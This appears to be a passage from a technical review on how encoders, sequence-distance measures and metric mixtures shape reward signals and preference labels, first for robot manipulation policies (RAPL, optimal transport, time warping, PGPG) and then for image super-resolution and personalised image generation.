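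In 2023, Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of the encoder by changing it while keeping the distance formula fixed. In October 2026, Luu and colleagues changed the formula, the encoder and the rule for combining demonstrations, one at a time. In the main simulated experiments of both studies, the policies received the true positions of objects from the simulator, and images were used only to compute rewards or labels. A poor encoder could therefore distort the training signal, but the policy would still have accurate object positions.

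### One distance formula, several encoders

The user in Tian and colleagues' experiments wanted more than a finished job. In one task, a robot had to push two objects to a goal area, and the user wanted them pushed together instead of one at a time. In another, the robot had to push an object to the goal without entering a forbidden zone. This user was simulated: a formula scored every moment of every video. For the grouping task it was

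$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2\rVert ,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances to the goal and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their positions. The score rises when the farther object gets closer to the goal and when the two objects get closer to each other. For the forbidden zone, the score was minus the object's distance to the goal, with a further 2 points off whenever the object came too close to the zone. One moment there cost as much as leaving the object two units farther from the goal.

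The robot's training did not use this formula directly. An encoder turned every frame into an embedding, optimal transport matched the frames of the robot's video to those of the nearest of ten expert videos, and the negative cost of each frame's match served as its reward. On a simulated Franka arm, the researchers repeated this with six encoders:

- a network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection;
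- R3M, trained on first-person videos of people going about everyday activities;
- MVP, trained to fill in hidden parts of images;
- the same MVP encoder after further training on images of the task;
- an encoder trained by temporal cycle consistency (TCC), which learns from 500 demonstrations to give frames at the same stage of a task similar embeddings;
- their own encoder, trained by a method they call representation-aligned preference-based learning, or RAPL.

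RAPL begins with the ImageNet network and retrains only the last layer, which outputs 32 numbers per image. The simulated user ranks three randomly drawn videos by the formula. The best video becomes the anchor of a triplet, and training adjusts the layer so that the second-best video lies closer to the anchor than the worst one. Suppose the second-best video starts at a distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the worst at 0.3, perhaps because the arm moves similarly in the worst and best videos. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the negative distance as the score, gives the user's ranking a probability of only 45%. If retraining changes the distances to 0.2 and 1.4, the probability rises to 77%. The researchers used 150 such rankings and did not change the optimal transport calculation.

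The user ranks the videos by quality but never says which ones look alike. Training treats a better video as one that is more like the best video, so the encoder learns to ignore visible differences that don't affect the ranking. A harder version of the task tested this by adding objects in distracting colours. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while none of the alternatives did much better than 10%.

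In the plain grouping task, the policy trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained directly on the user's formula. No other encoder gave a success rate much above 10%. Tian and colleagues also measured how well each reward followed the user's score over 100 videos. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

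| Source of the reward | Franka, two objects | Kuka, two objects | Franka, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| MVP, further trained on the task | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| ImageNet | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Reward model trained on the rankings | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

RAPL's rankings came only from videos of the Franka, a different arm from the Kuka, so the retrained encoder had learned something about the objects and not just the look of one robot. For the general-purpose encoders, the correlations are so close to zero that the reward carried almost no information about what the user wanted. More images of the task helped a little, but they contained no information about the user's preferences.

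The comparison between 70% and 10% is uneven, though, because RAPL learned from rankings that the user's own formula had produced and the other five encoders did not. A fairer comparison is with the reward model in the last row, which learned from the same 150 rankings to predict a score directly from an image. It also stayed at about 10%, and doubling its rankings to 300 improved it only slightly, while RAPL still reached about 45% with 25 rankings. So the rankings were necessary, and using them to train the encoder was much more efficient than using them to learn the whole reward at once.

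### Rewarding progress through a forbidden zone

For the TCC encoder, the forbidden-zone task used a simpler reward based on the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the current image and a goal image, without optimal transport. This reward rose as the object approached the goal, even when it passed through the zone. TCC learns to recognise how far along a task is, and an object can be equally close to the goal inside or outside the zone, so the zone had a weight close to zero.

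Tian and colleagues also tested a two-object task without the grouping preference, so the user cared only about getting both objects to the goal. TCC and RAPL led to comparable final success rates, which shows that TCC was good enough to train a robot for this user.

Newer reward models have the same fault as those encoders, which are now several years old. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three current models that score robot videos, including one that queried GPT-5. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards because the lid was visibly on its way to the table. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with human evaluators on how to rank pairs of runs 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, where how the robot does the job matters more, agreement fell to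 between 52% and 62%, not far above chance.

### Twenty real rankings

The 2023 study had no real users or robots. Tian, Wu and colleagues added both in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (December 2024), and they used RAPL to build preference pairs instead of rewards. For each of three tasks, they trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that deliberately mixed several ways of doing the task. A person then ranked videos of the policy 20 times. The researchers retrained the encoder on these rankings, used its distances to generate 200 more rankings automatically, and trained the policy on those with DPO.

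The preferences were about how the robot should handle each object. It was to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by the edge to avoid crushing the chips, and take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each of 15 arrangements of the objects, the robot sampled 100 motion plans, grouped them into four kinds and carried out the most probable kind. The user graded the result as good or bad. The table shows the share graded good.

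| Source of the preference labels | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward model, from the same 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward model, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TCC with optimal transport | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MVP with optimal transport | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
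| R3M with optimal transport | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 15 trials per cell, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so the table cannot show that RAPL's labels beat 100 human rankings on the cup task. The gap between RAPL and R3M on the chips task, 0.7 against 0.1, is much harder to attribute to chance. On two of the three tasks, the robot also performed worse after training with R3M's labels than before. RAPL does save labour, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. But Tian and colleagues do not state how many people ranked the videos, so the result is little help in judging whether an encoder fitted to one person would suit another.

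### Four ways to compare sequences of steps

RAPL corrects what the encoder represents in each frame but still uses optimal transport, which ignores the order of frames. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that a robot that reaches the final state early and then leaves it can therefore score as well as one that ends there.

Temporal optimal transport lets each moment of the rollout match only moments of the demonstration within a fixed number of steps, and it compares short runs of frames instead of single ones. With two expert videos per task, the method raised average success on nine simulated tasks to 61.1%, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier optimal transport method tested. The time window assumes that the robot moves at about the expert's speed. If a demonstration runs a, b, c, d, e and a robot hesitates and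 produces a, a, a, b, c, plain optimal transport gives a distance of 0.4. With a window of one step, the robot's b and c come too late to match the expert's, and the distance doubles to 0.8.

Dynamic time warping, an older technique from speech recognition, handles changes of speed differently. It finds the cheapest way to walk through both sequences from start to end without ever stepping back, and it may pause in one while advancing in the other. If $c(i,j)$ is the difference between step $i$ of the rollout and step $j$ of the demonstration, the lowest total cost up to that point is

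$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Hesitating does not lower the robot's similarity score, because the repeated frames can all match the same frame of the demonstration. If the robot skips a step, the score drops only by the amount due to the mismatched frames, even if no later step can work without the skipped one.

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, use a fourth measure, ordered coverage, which treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and asks whether the robot has reached all of them in order. For a demonstration with $n$ frames, the calculation is

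$$m(t,j) = e^{-\lambda \lVert o_t - \tilde o_j\rVert}, \qquad C(t,j) = \max\big(m(t,j)\,C(t,j-1),\; C(t-1,j)\big), \qquad R_t = m(t,n)\,C(t,n-1).$$

The match $m(t,j)$ measures how well the robot's view $o_t$ at time $t$ fits frame $\tilde o_j$ of the demonstration. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance, faster for larger $\lambda$. $C(t,j)$ is the credit for having covered subgoals 1 to $j$ in order by time $t$. The robot either keeps the credit it already had or earns new credit by matching subgoal $j$ after covering the earlier ones. The progress score $R_t$ is the credit for everything before the last subgoal multiplied by the current match to the last one.

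Suppose a task has three steps: grasp a nut, lift it, and place it on a rod. The match $m$ is 0.9 when the robot is at the given step and 0.1 otherwise, with full credit before the first subgoal and no credit before the rollout starts. A robot that grasps, lifts and places has credit 0.9 for the first subgoal after one step and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first two after the second step. Its final score is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. A robot that never lifts gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first two subgoals and a final score of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081. The table compares the four measures, with a cost of 0 for identical steps and 1 for different ones.

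| Rollout | Optimal transport distance | With a one-step window | Time-warping cost | Ordered coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, lift, place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Grasp, grasp, place | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.081 |
| Place, lift, grasp | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.009 |

Lower distances and costs are better, as is higher coverage. Plain optimal transport ranks the reversed run above the one with a missing lift, and the other three metrics give the opposite label.

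### From progress scores to labels

Luu and colleagues call their method progress-guided preference generation, or PGPG. They start with policies that succeed about 40% of the time on five simulated tabletop tasks, collect 500 rollouts per task, and add about 120 human demonstrations (80 for the hardest task). A program draws pairs of short segments from the rollouts and demonstrations, scores each segment for progress, and labels the higher-scoring one as better. It discards pairs with nearly equal scores. They then train with a method related to DPO, as in the traffic study.

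How a segment is scored turned out to matter as much as the measure of progress. Because $R_t$ already counts everything achieved so far, adding it up over the segment's steps gives a robot standing idle after finishing a task a higher score than one still completing it. PGPG instead subtracts the score just before the segment began from the score at its end, so the idle segment gets zero. Luu and colleagues call this marginal progress scoring.

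The table gives success rates after training, in percent, averaged over three training runs with 50 attempts each.

| Progress measure | Lift a cube | Move a can | Square nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| Temporal optimal transport | 20.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Same, marginal scoring | 82.0 | 72.0 | 51.3 |
| Dynamic time warping | 90.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| Same, marginal scoring | 80.0 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
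| Ordered coverage | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 |
| Same, marginal scoring (PGPG) | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

Lifting a cube is the easiest of the five tasks, and it produced the widest spread in success rates. The starting policy succeeded 44.0% of the time. Training on labels from temporal optimal transport lowered this to 20.7%, while labels from time warping raised it to 90.7% and labels from PGPG raised it to 96.7%. The rollouts, demonstrations and training method were the same in each case. Ordered coverage without marginal scoring also lowered the success rate, to 32.0%, so handling order correctly is not enough if the labels use the scores badly.

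The ranking of the measures varies by task. On the square nut, plain time warping did as well as PGPG, and marginal scoring made it worse. PGPG's advantage is clearer on the two longest tasks. On the hardest, where the robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, PGPG reached 56.0% and no other measure exceeded 41.3%. Luu and colleagues explain this by noting that ordered coverage is guaranteed to rise with the number of subgoals covered, while the other two measures are not.

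Temporal optimal transport did best in Fu and colleagues' experiments and worst here on the cube. Fu and colleagues used it as a reward for reinforcement learning, while Luu and colleagues used it to label segments, so the results don't contradict each other. The choice of references may also have contributed to the poor result on the cube. As described below, Luu and colleagues compare rollouts with the shortest demonstrations, which come from quick operators. If they used the same references for all the measures, temporal optimal transport was at a disadvantage because its time window assumes equal speed. Luu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

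The scores in the three-step example also favour later steps. Under ordered coverage, the lift raises the score by 0.072 and the placement raises it by 0.648, nine times as much, because the score multiplies the matches together and stays low until the last one. A segment from late in a task can therefore score higher than an equally competent one from early on. With real images, the size of this effect depends on $\lambda$ and on how similar neighbouring frames look. In a later experiment with a larger robot model, Luu and colleagues compared only segments that began at nearly the same level of progress, which removes much of the problem.

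### Which encoder, and which demonstration

On the square nut, PGPG reached 72.0% with R3M and 52.7% with VC-1, both encoders built for robots. With SigLIP2, a general encoder for images and text, it reached 42.7%, barely above the starting policy's 39.3%. On the cube, an easier task, R3M and VC-1 were nearly equal (96.7% and 96.0%), so testing only on the cube would not have shown the difference between them.

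In the 2024 study, labels from R3M made the real robot handle chips and forks worse. R3M may succeed here because the criterion is different. Luu and colleagues count whether the nut ends up on the rod, which R3M apparently tracks well, while the 2024 users cared whether the fingers touched the handle or the tines. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the tasks and the measures of progress also differed. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) found that encoders' performance also varied across settings when they supplied a policy's input instead of its labels. R3M did well in a simulator that imitates real rooms, large general encoders did poorly in one with unrealistic graphics, and no encoder was best everywhere.

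PGPG scores each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the highest score. Averaging the scores instead lowered success on the square nut from 72.0% to 52.7%, as large a loss as replacing R3M with VC-1. On the cube, the loss was 6 points. Suppose one operator approaches the nut from the left and another from the right. A segment that approaches decisively from the left has a progress score of 0.7 against the first demonstration and 0.1 against the second, while a hesitant segment down the middle scores 0.45 against both. Averaging ranks the hesitant segment higher, at 0.45 to 0.40, while taking the maximum ranks the decisive one higher, at 0.7 to 0.45.

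Because PGPG takes the maximum separately for every segment, a rollout can follow one operator at first and another later without losing credit. However, the maximum can also give high scores for copying bad demonstrations. Four of the five tasks use recordings from operators of mixed skill, and a segment that closely follows the clumsiest reference scores as well as one that follows the best. Averaging would dilute the influence of the bad references. Still, the maximum gave clearly better results on these tasks, where any route to the goal counts as success. If it also matters how the robot reaches the goal, a developer would first have to check the quality of the references.

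### Quick references and progress that runs forward

The references are the shortest demonstrations available, with 10 for the cube, 20 for the can and 40 for the other tasks. Luu and colleagues list this choice among the experimental settings and report no comparison with other selections. Short demonstrations tend to contain fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to choose them, but they also tend to come from people who hurried. Demonstrations in which the operator slowed down near a fragile object or paused to check a grip are less likely to be among the references.

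The labels favour speed in another way. Ordered coverage alone does not penalise delay, since a robot that waits before grasping ends with the same score. But PGPG compares progress over segments of equal length, so a robot that covers more of the task in 200 steps beats one that covers less. Gentle handling therefore loses the comparison if it takes longer, even when the developer prefers it. Luu and colleagues report success rates and do not measure force, contact or care, so their experiments cannot show whether this happened.

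PGPG also assumes that progress runs forward. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that it may score tasks badly if they require strategic backtracking, but they did not measure the effect. Under the formula, a robot that drops the nut after lifting it keeps the credit for the lift, so the drop does not lower its score. Grasping and lifting the nut again then adds nothing to the score. A segment that consists only of this recovery scores zero and ranks below almost any segment with visible progress, so training makes the recovery less likely. Longer segments reduce the problem, since the retreat and the success that follows it can fall into the same segment.

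The score $R_t$ can fall, although Luu and colleagues describe it as never falling. The accumulated credit $C$ never falls, but $R_t$ as they define it includes the current match to the final subgoal. If a robot places the nut and then returns to the grasping position, its score drops from 0.729 to 0.081. This drop is useful if the robot has undone its work, but misleading if it has only moved its arm out of the way.

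How much this matters depends on how often successful runs lose progress along the way. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,156 successful runs of a real robot and marked the mistakes. Parcel handling had about one mistake in every 108 runs, so assuming forward progress would be nearly harmless there. Scanning and storing medicine bottles, where some runs came from a policy that a person corrected, had about one in every three runs, mostly empty grasps and dropped bottles. *UR-VC* (2026), a study of robots that handle cloth, found more backward movement. It estimated that 13.4% of frames began a stretch of about 1.7 seconds in which the state of the cloth got worse. Labels based on elapsed time can't show these setbacks because they rise at every step.

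A robot can also retreat on purpose, for example to get a better grip. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a distance to the goal may count such a retreat as a setback, while a measure trained on elapsed time may credit it whether or not it helps. They also tested 27 systems that evaluate robot videos, using runs where the state of the task got worse or never reached completion. In these runs, the scores from nearly two thirds of the systems usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to reward only the final image, by its closeness to successful end states, instead of scoring the path, because similarity to the goal rarely rises steadily even in a valid run. They have not yet trained a robot this way, and such a reward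 would again ignore the forbidden zone.

### Incompetence or a different preference?

A low success rate can mean that a robot never learned the job or that it learned to do it in a way the user dislikes. Only the second is a change in learned values, meaning what a trained system tends to favour when outcomes conflict. In the 2023 study, success required a high score from the user's formula, so a robot that pushed the objects to the goal one by one could be marked as failing, the same result as a robot that did nothing useful.

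Tian and colleagues found that, after 350 rounds of training, the policy that used the directly learned reward model scored highly on that model but still had a true success rate close to zero, so training had optimised the wrong objective. They report no such check for the other encoders. Since R3M, ImageNet and MVP gave rewards almost unrelated to the user's score, those robots may have learned nothing coherent. The case for a changed preference is stronger with TCC, which could teach the task when only progress mattered and gave high rewards to a specific behaviour that the user had ruled out.

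The 2024 hardware experiment gives the most direct evidence of such a change. Tian and colleagues report that the starting policy could already complete the tasks and that its demonstrations included several ways of doing each one. Training on 200 generated rankings changed which way the robot tried first. After training on RAPL's labels, it mostly took the cup by the handle, while after training on R3M's, it seldom held the bag as the user wished. However, the user gave each run a single grade, so a bad grade could also reflect a clumsy attempt at the right grip.

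The figures from Luu and colleagues mainly measure competence. The goal of lifting the cube is not in dispute, so a policy whose success rate falls from 44.0% to 20.7% has become worse at the task. Changes in what the robot favours would appear among the successful runs, for instance in their speed, their force or how often the robot goes back after a bad grip, but the success rate doesn't record any of these. Better labels also can't always make up for a lack of skill. In the experiment with the larger robot model, PGPG raised average success on ten tasks from 50.5% to 72.1%. But on one of them, putting two coffee pots on a stove, the starting policy failed in all 20 rollouts, and success after training was only 1.3%.

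## Image restoration and personalised images

Two photographs look easier to compare than two robot videos, because each pixel of one has a counterpart in the other. In image restoration, a model rebuilds a sharp picture from a degraded one, such as a small, noisy or compressed picture. Restoration that adds pixels is called super-resolution. Researchers usually make the training data by degrading good photographs, so a program can rank several restorations by how close they are to the original.

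Many different sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so the model has to guess the original. Metrics differ in which guesses they score highest.

### Three measures of closeness

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the mean squared error between pixels (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible pixel value, and PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR is better, and doubling the squared error lowers it by 3 dB. For restorations of the same photograph, PSNR and squared error always give the same ranking, and so the same preference labels.

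The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images $x$ and $y$ and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

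Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a neural network trained on photographs and adding up the weighted differences between their internal features. The weights come from people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A lower score means a closer match. Two patches of grass with different blades can have a large pixel error but a moderate LPIPS distance.

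### Why squared error prefers a blur

Suppose a bright edge one pixel wide falls on one of two neighbouring pixels, and the small picture merges both into a single grey one. With 1 for white and 0 for black, the original was either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability. A model that draws a sharp edge is right half the time. Its squared error, added over the two pixels, is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so it averages 1. A model that blurs the edge, making both pixels mid-grey (0.5, 0.5), always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. As with the five experts' answers earlier, squared error favours the mean, even though neither possible original looks like it.

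Absolute error averages 1 for both models. SSIM over these two pixels also gives them nearly the same average, since a correct edge scores 1, a misplaced one about −1 and the blur about 0.

Preference labels weaken the pull towards blur because they record which image won but not by how much. If an edge could be in either of two places, a blurred image and a sharp one each win half of the comparisons. With three possible places, an evenly blurred image loses only when the sharp edge is in the right place, so it wins two thirds of the comparisons under both squared and absolute error. The more places the edge could be, the more often the labels favour blur, provided the model produces blurred candidates.

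Counting only exact matches prevents averaging but introduces another bias. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and blank squares, then restored each to its most probable original. As the noise increased, blank squares came to dominate the results, although only one in eleven source images was blank. The blank was the most probable single image because all blanks are identical, while every digit is drawn differently.

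### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Could a better metric make the most accurate restoration look natural as well? Blau and Michaeli show that no metric can guarantee this. Let $X$ be the original, $Y$ the degraded picture and $\hat X$ the restoration. Their perception-distortion function is

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D.$$

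$\Delta$ is any measure of distance to the original, and $d$ measures how far the distribution of restored images, $p_{\hat X}$, is from that of natural ones, $p_X$. The minimum is taken over all restoration methods, so $P(D)$ is the best realism achievable with an average error of at most $D$. When $d$ is the total variation distance, an ideal observer correctly tells real images from restored ones with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d$.

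They prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows. If $d$ is convex, as most common choices are, the curve is convex too, so the last small gains in accuracy reduce realism the most. For squared error, they also prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, a loss of at most 3 dB in PSNR. A method can achieve perfect realism by drawing a sharp image at random, according to how probable each one is given the degraded image. In the two-pixel example, this raises the error from 0.5 to 1, the maximum under the bound.

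As *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes, the original proof established the curve's general properties but left its exact form open. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives that form for squared error, crediting it to Freirich and colleagues:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

$D^*$ is the minimum error, $P^*$ is the realism gap of the blur that achieves it, and $P$ is the gap a developer will accept, with all gaps measured by a form of optimal transport. Halfway between the blur and a sharp edge, the two-pixel model would draw a faint edge, either (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75), with an average error of 0.625. Moving from the blur to the faint edge adds 0.125 to the error, and moving from the faint edge to a sharp one adds another 0.375.

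The theorem limits only the best possible methods, so a method far from the limit can still improve in both fidelity to the original and realism. The trade-off can also be gentler under one metric than another. In Blau and Michaeli's comparison of 16 super-resolution methods (evaluation only), the trade-off tended to be less severe for metrics that capture meaning. The theorem defines realism as a property of a whole collection of images, so a method that ignored its input and returned random genuine photographs would have perfect realism. The theorem therefore does not show that realistic details are true, or that people prefer the more realistic of two restorations.

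### Preference pairs from nine metrics

In *DP²O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for super-resolution from a mixture of metrics. They degraded 30,000 photographs and produced up to 64 restorations of each by changing the random seed. They then scored every restoration with nine metrics. Three of them, LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR, compare the restoration with the original. The other six, including MUSIQ, MANIQA and Q-Align, are models trained to judge image quality without a reference. The researchers left out PSNR and SSIM because they consider these poor measures of how an image looks.

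They rescaled each metric so that the worst restoration of a photograph got 0 and the best got 1, and then gave the two groups equal weight:

$$R = \frac{0.5}{3}\sum_{\text{with reference}} \bar s + \frac{0.5}{6}\sum_{\text{without}} \bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is a rescaled score. Only half of each label therefore depends on distance to the original. For a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, they paired the 8 best of 32 restorations with the 8 worst. For a large one with 12 billion, they paired the 4 best of 64 with the 4 worst. They trained with a version of DPO that gives somewhat more weight to pairs with a larger gap in score.

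Rescaling can make the label of a pair depend on the other candidates. Suppose A scores 0.80 for closeness and 50 for appearance, while B scores 0.70 and 60. If a third candidate scores 0.30 and 55, the closeness gap between A and B shrinks to a fifth of the range, and B wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the third candidate scores 0.75 and 10 instead, the appearance gap shrinks and A wins by 0.9 to 0.5. The label flips even though A, B, the metrics and the weights are unchanged. Pairing only the extremes of a large group reduces this risk.

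On the RealSR benchmark of real photographs, MUSIQ rose from 70.44 to 73.16 for the small model and from 69.60 to 72.77 for the large one. PSNR fell from 23.61 to 22.49 dB for the small model but only from 23.58 to 23.49 dB for the large one. The reference metrics used in the labels gave mixed results. LPIPS improved for the small model (0.4146 to 0.4045) and worsened slightly for the large one (0.4004 to 0.4024), and the small model got worse on both TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR. The labels gave the appearance metrics and the reference metrics equal weight, but the two groups did not improve equally. One possible reason is that the six appearance metrics mostly rank the candidates alike, so their average separates the candidates more than the average of the three reference metrics, which rank them differently.

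Human ratings support the gain in appearance. For each model, ten participants compared restorations of 20 scenes. They preferred the newly trained version 67.5% of the time for the small model and 69.5% for the large one. However, participants chose the best high-quality version of the degraded image without seeing the original, so they could notice a garbled face but could not tell if a convincing face belonged to someone else.

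Training on these pairs also corrected some false details. In one example, the large model restored two dice with nine dots on a face before training and the correct six afterwards. Wu and colleagues chose which examples to show, so we can't tell from this one how often training adds errors instead.

### What happens when the mix changes

Wu and colleagues use example images to show how the mix of metrics affects restoration. Training on the reference metrics alone smoothed away detail, while training on the other six alone encouraged invented detail. A follow-up study from the same group, *GDPO-SR* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports numerical results. It generalises training on pairs by generating six restorations at a time and weighting each by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. The reward combines PSNR with two measures of appearance, MANIQA and MUSIQ. In the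 table, lower is better for LPIPS and higher is better for the other two.

| Reward | LPIPS | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2689 | 69.06 | 0.6617 |
| PSNR only | 0.2642 | 67.68 | 0.6359 |
| Appearance only | 0.2866 | 69.80 | 0.6914 |
| Half and half | 0.2660 | 68.42 | 0.6331 |
| Weights that depend on the image | 0.2675 | 69.42 | 0.6760 |

The LPIPS and CLIPIQA columns are the most informative because neither metric was part of the reward. Rewarding PSNR alone brought the restorations closer to the originals but made them look worse, and rewarding appearance alone did the opposite. Here an even split between fidelity and appearance lowered both appearance scores below those of the starting model, whereas in *DP²O-SR* an even split using other metrics raised them. A description of such a reward therefore needs to name the metrics as well as their weights.

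The last row gives PSNR more weight in images with large smooth areas and appearance more weight in images full of fine detail. Yi and colleagues reason that buildings must be restored accurately, while some invented detail is acceptable in foliage. They write that fixed weights did worse on all metrics, but the half-and-half reward was slightly better on LPIPS. Their rule measures how detailed an image is, not how much errors matter, so it might give appearance more weight on a page of small print, even though accuracy matters more there than in foliage.

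In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, the reward depends on the quality of the input instead:

$$R = F\,Q_{\text{in}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{in}}/7}\,(Q_{\text{out}} - Q_{\text{in}}).$$

$Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are quality scores from 1 to 5 for the degraded and the restored picture. $F$ measures closeness to the original from 0 to 1, based on the perceptual metric DISTS. When no original exists, a trained model estimates $F$. When $F$ is 0.8, the formula reduces the credit for improved quality by 3% if the input scored 1, and by 12% if it scored 4. The formula therefore penalises invented detail less when the input is worse. This suits old holiday photographs but not blurred images of number plates, where invented detail does the most harm when the input is worst.

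When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the gain in quality, MUSIQ rose from 68.57 to 71.83, but PSNR fell from 22.71 to 21.38 dB, and the model produced artefacts that raised the scores without improving the picture. The full formula gave nearly the same MUSIQ, 71.41, with a PSNR of 22.36 dB. In a separate comparison, 27 researchers judged four methods on 12 images for appearance and consistency with the degraded input. They gave the model trained with the full formula 47.62% of their votes and *DP²O-SR* 27.68%.

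Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *RefReward-SR*, using a reward that combines LPIPS with a judge of sharpness and a model trained on human rankings. Removing LPIPS raised MUSIQ from 71.70 to 74.55 but worsened the LPIPS distance from 0.3202 to 0.4026, and the added details departed further from the input.

They also measured, for evaluation only, how often existing metrics agreed with human preferences between restorations. PSNR agreed 41.8% of the time, SSIM 51.8% and LPIPS 62.5%, compared with 84.7% agreement among the annotators. Preference pairs labelled by PSNR would have contradicted these annotators more often than not. But the annotators ranked images by plausibility and consistency with the degraded picture, so PSNR's low agreement does not mean that it measures closeness to the original poorly.

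### Sharp details that are false

A blur shows the viewer that information is missing, but a sharp restoration can hide this. How much harm this does depends on what the picture is for. Nobody is harmed if a model invents leaves on a distant tree, but *Hallucination Score* (2025) documents that super-resolution models can also turn a face into another person's or change the words on a sign.

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which covers evaluation only, describes a network that enlarged a CT scan fourfold. The enlarged scan showed two loops of bowel where the full-resolution scan had one continuous loop, and it included an added structure that looked like plaque. Both errors became clear only in comparison with the full-resolution scan. *Interpretable Orthogonal Latent Diffusion with Scale-Selective Uncertainty for Medical Image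 Super-Resolution* (Jadhav and French, 2026) describes the same danger in brain scans. Its model marks the areas where the fine detail is least certain, which at least shows a reader where to be suspicious.

Closeness to the original does not reliably prevent such errors, because most metrics average over the whole image. If a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 512 by 512 image is wrong by half the brightness range, it adds as much squared error as shifting every pixel by 4 of 255 brightness levels, which a viewer would barely notice. A restoration with a false lesion can therefore score better than a slightly dull one. Kc and colleagues instead compare the restoration with the original patch by patch and at several levels of detail.

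*Hallucination Score* used the language model GPT-4o to rate false detail in restored images. Its ratings differed from the human average about as much as an individual person's did. In an evaluation of four restoration models, the study measured each metric's rank correlation with freedom from false detail. MUSIQ scores had a correlation of −0.23, meaning that higher scores went with slightly more false detail. LPIPS reached only 0.17. Distances between embeddings from DINO and CLIP, two general image encoders, reached 0.26 to 0.35, which is better but still weak. The study then used such distances as training rewards and reported less false detail with no loss of visual quality.

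### Personalised images

DINO and CLIP are also commonly used to measure likeness in personalised image generation, where a user supplies a photograph of a person, pet or object and asks for it in a new scene, such as "my dog on a beach". CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and DINO was trained on images alone. For people, developers often use a face-recognition encoder such as ArcFace, which was trained to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. As with robots, the choice of encoder determines which differences affect the similarity score.

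*UMO* (2025) trains an image generator with a reward equal to the cosine similarity between the face embeddings of the generated image and the reference photograph. It has no term for the requested pose, expression or setting. An exact copy of the face gets the maximum reward of 1, so the reward can favour copying even when the user asked for something else. The background has little effect on a face encoder's output because its input is only the face, but a reward that uses an encoder on the whole picture can also favour a copied background.

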